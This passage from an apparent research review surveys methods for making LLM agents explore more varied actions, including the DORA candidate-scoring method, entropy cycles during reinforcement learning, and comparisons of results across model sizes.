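Gurjar and colleagues tried to get more varied actions from agents without retraining them. In their method, DORA, the model first classifies itself as confident or stuck. If it is confident, it takes its most likely action. If it is stuck, it lists 20 possible actions, and the program removes any that the agent has already tried in the same situation.

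The program then scores each remaining action as a whole:

$$s(a)=0.8\,\mu(a)-0.2\,v(a)$$

Here $\mu(a)$ is the average log-probability of the action's tokens and $v(a)$ is the variance of those log-probabilities, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The variance term penalises commands that contain a few very unlikely tokens, since these are often malformed. The program then draws an action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s(a)}$, so $\lambda$ works like an inverse temperature for whole actions, and lower values give more variety. In the text games, the model set $\lambda$ itself, with a median of 2.5. At that setting, an action that scores 0.5 higher than another is about 3.5 times as likely.

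They first tested a simpler version, with a fixed schedule for $\lambda$, on a bandit with five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the agent had 500 presses. At a temperature of 0.7, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 pressed the best button only 10% of the time. In 18 of 20 runs, it never pressed that button in the second half of the game. With DORA, it pressed the best button 70% of the time, compared with 82% for a standard bandit algorithm.

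But just raising the temperature to 1.5 gave 68%. Every valid reply in this game is the same sentence with a different colour in it, so the wording barely varies and the extra randomness affects which action the model chooses.

Raising the temperature worked much worse in TextWorld, a set of cooking games in which the agent types commands to find and prepare ingredients. Llama's score fell from 39% of the available points at temperature 0 to 14% at 1 and zero at 1.5. DORA raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 45.5%, from 31.43% with ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model writes a short thought before each action.

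How the program chose among candidates mattered as much as the list. When it picked at random from lists made the same way, Qwen scored only 15%, about half its score with a plain prompt. Kwok and colleagues similarly found that rephrasing a robot's instruction at random didn't help without a verifier.

These results suggest that the agents could still produce many of the actions that ordinary sampling missed. Llama reached more than twice as many different situations in TextWorld with DORA as with the other prompting methods. The model could write the necessary commands when asked for a list, and its probabilities were accurate enough to use for picking out useful ones.

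Some of the gain may come from the ban on repeating actions. Llama repeated an action in the same situation 185 times with DORA and more than 600 times with each of the other methods. Gurjar and colleagues didn't test the ban by itself or score actions drawn one at a time, so their results don't show how much the list contributed. No method got the three smaller models they tested above 2.8% in AlfWorld, a set of household tasks.

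### Entropy during agent training

Training made agents less varied in the board games and mazes, but it does not always do so. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) seems to show the same effect on bandits. After reinforcement learning, agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters committed to one option sooner and abandoned the best option more often than the original model did. But in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), also on bandits, reinforcement learning increased the share of available options that the agent tried at least once by 13%.

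Entropy can also rise and fall repeatedly during training. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents with 1 to 7 billion parameters on household tasks, online shopping and answering questions with a search engine. Entropy usually fell at first, as the agents learned the required format for their actions. It then rose sharply, subsided and rose again.

Their explanation starts from the fact that successful and failed attempts often look very similar inside the network. Reinforcement learning makes failed attempts less likely, and if these resemble successful ones, the successful ones become less likely too. Suppose attempt $j$ has advantage $A_j$, which is its reward relative to the others in its group, and $c_j$ measures how strongly a push on that attempt moves the whole group on average. The group's average log-probability then changes in proportion to

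$$\sum_j A_j c_j$$

If a successful attempt has $A=1$ and $c=1$ and a failed one has $A=-1$ and $c=2$, the sum of $Ac$ over the two is −1, so the average falls. Entropy rises because the outputs that had been most likely lose probability. The agent's attempts then become more varied and interfere less with one another. Successful attempts regain probability and entropy falls, until the attempts are so alike that the cycle starts again.

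The extra entropy did little to help steering. During the eruptions, agents repeated sentences more often and, in the shopping task, selected product features that weren't on the page. Some of these behaviors persisted after entropy fell, because attempts that contained them could still earn a reward. Li and colleagues reduced the eruptions by also training the network to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Over three runs, this raised Llama 3.2 3B's success rate on the shopping task from 67% to 77% but barely changed Qwen2.5 7B's.

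### Comparisons across model sizes

None of these studies isolates the effect of model size on how varied an agent's actions are, so they are mainly evidence about training and sampling methods. Gurjar and colleagues come closest, because they tested DORA on two sizes of Llama 3.1. The table shows average scores as percentages of the available points.

| Environment | 8 billion, plain prompt | 8 billion, DORA | 70 billion, plain prompt | 70 billion, DORA |
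|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 40.7 | 50.2 | 64.0 | 71.1 |
| TextWorldExpress | 48.3 | 52.9 | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| AlfWorld | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 15.5 | 16.9 | 54.4 | 63.4 |
| Jericho | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The average gain was 3.6 points for the smaller model and 5.0 for the larger one, so there is no sign that the larger model benefited less. But the two models used the method at very different rates. In TextWorld, the smaller one explored at 4% of steps and the larger one at 21%. The study also doesn't report how varied each model's candidate actions were.

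In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Gemma 2 models of every size tested gave too much probability to an option once it had earned a reward. They kept choosing it even when a better one might have been available.

In *BODHI*, Saha and colleagues measured how evenly each of four models divided its preference between two given ways to continue a solution. Compared with distillation, reinforcement learning lowered the entropy of this choice more in the larger models, by 0.006 in the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.007 in the 9-billion one, 0.023 in the 12-billion one and 0.035 in the 32-billion one. These differences may have nothing to do with size, because the models come from different families or generations and were trained differently. Reinforcement learning followed distillation in the 8- and 12-billion models but started directly from the base model in the other two.
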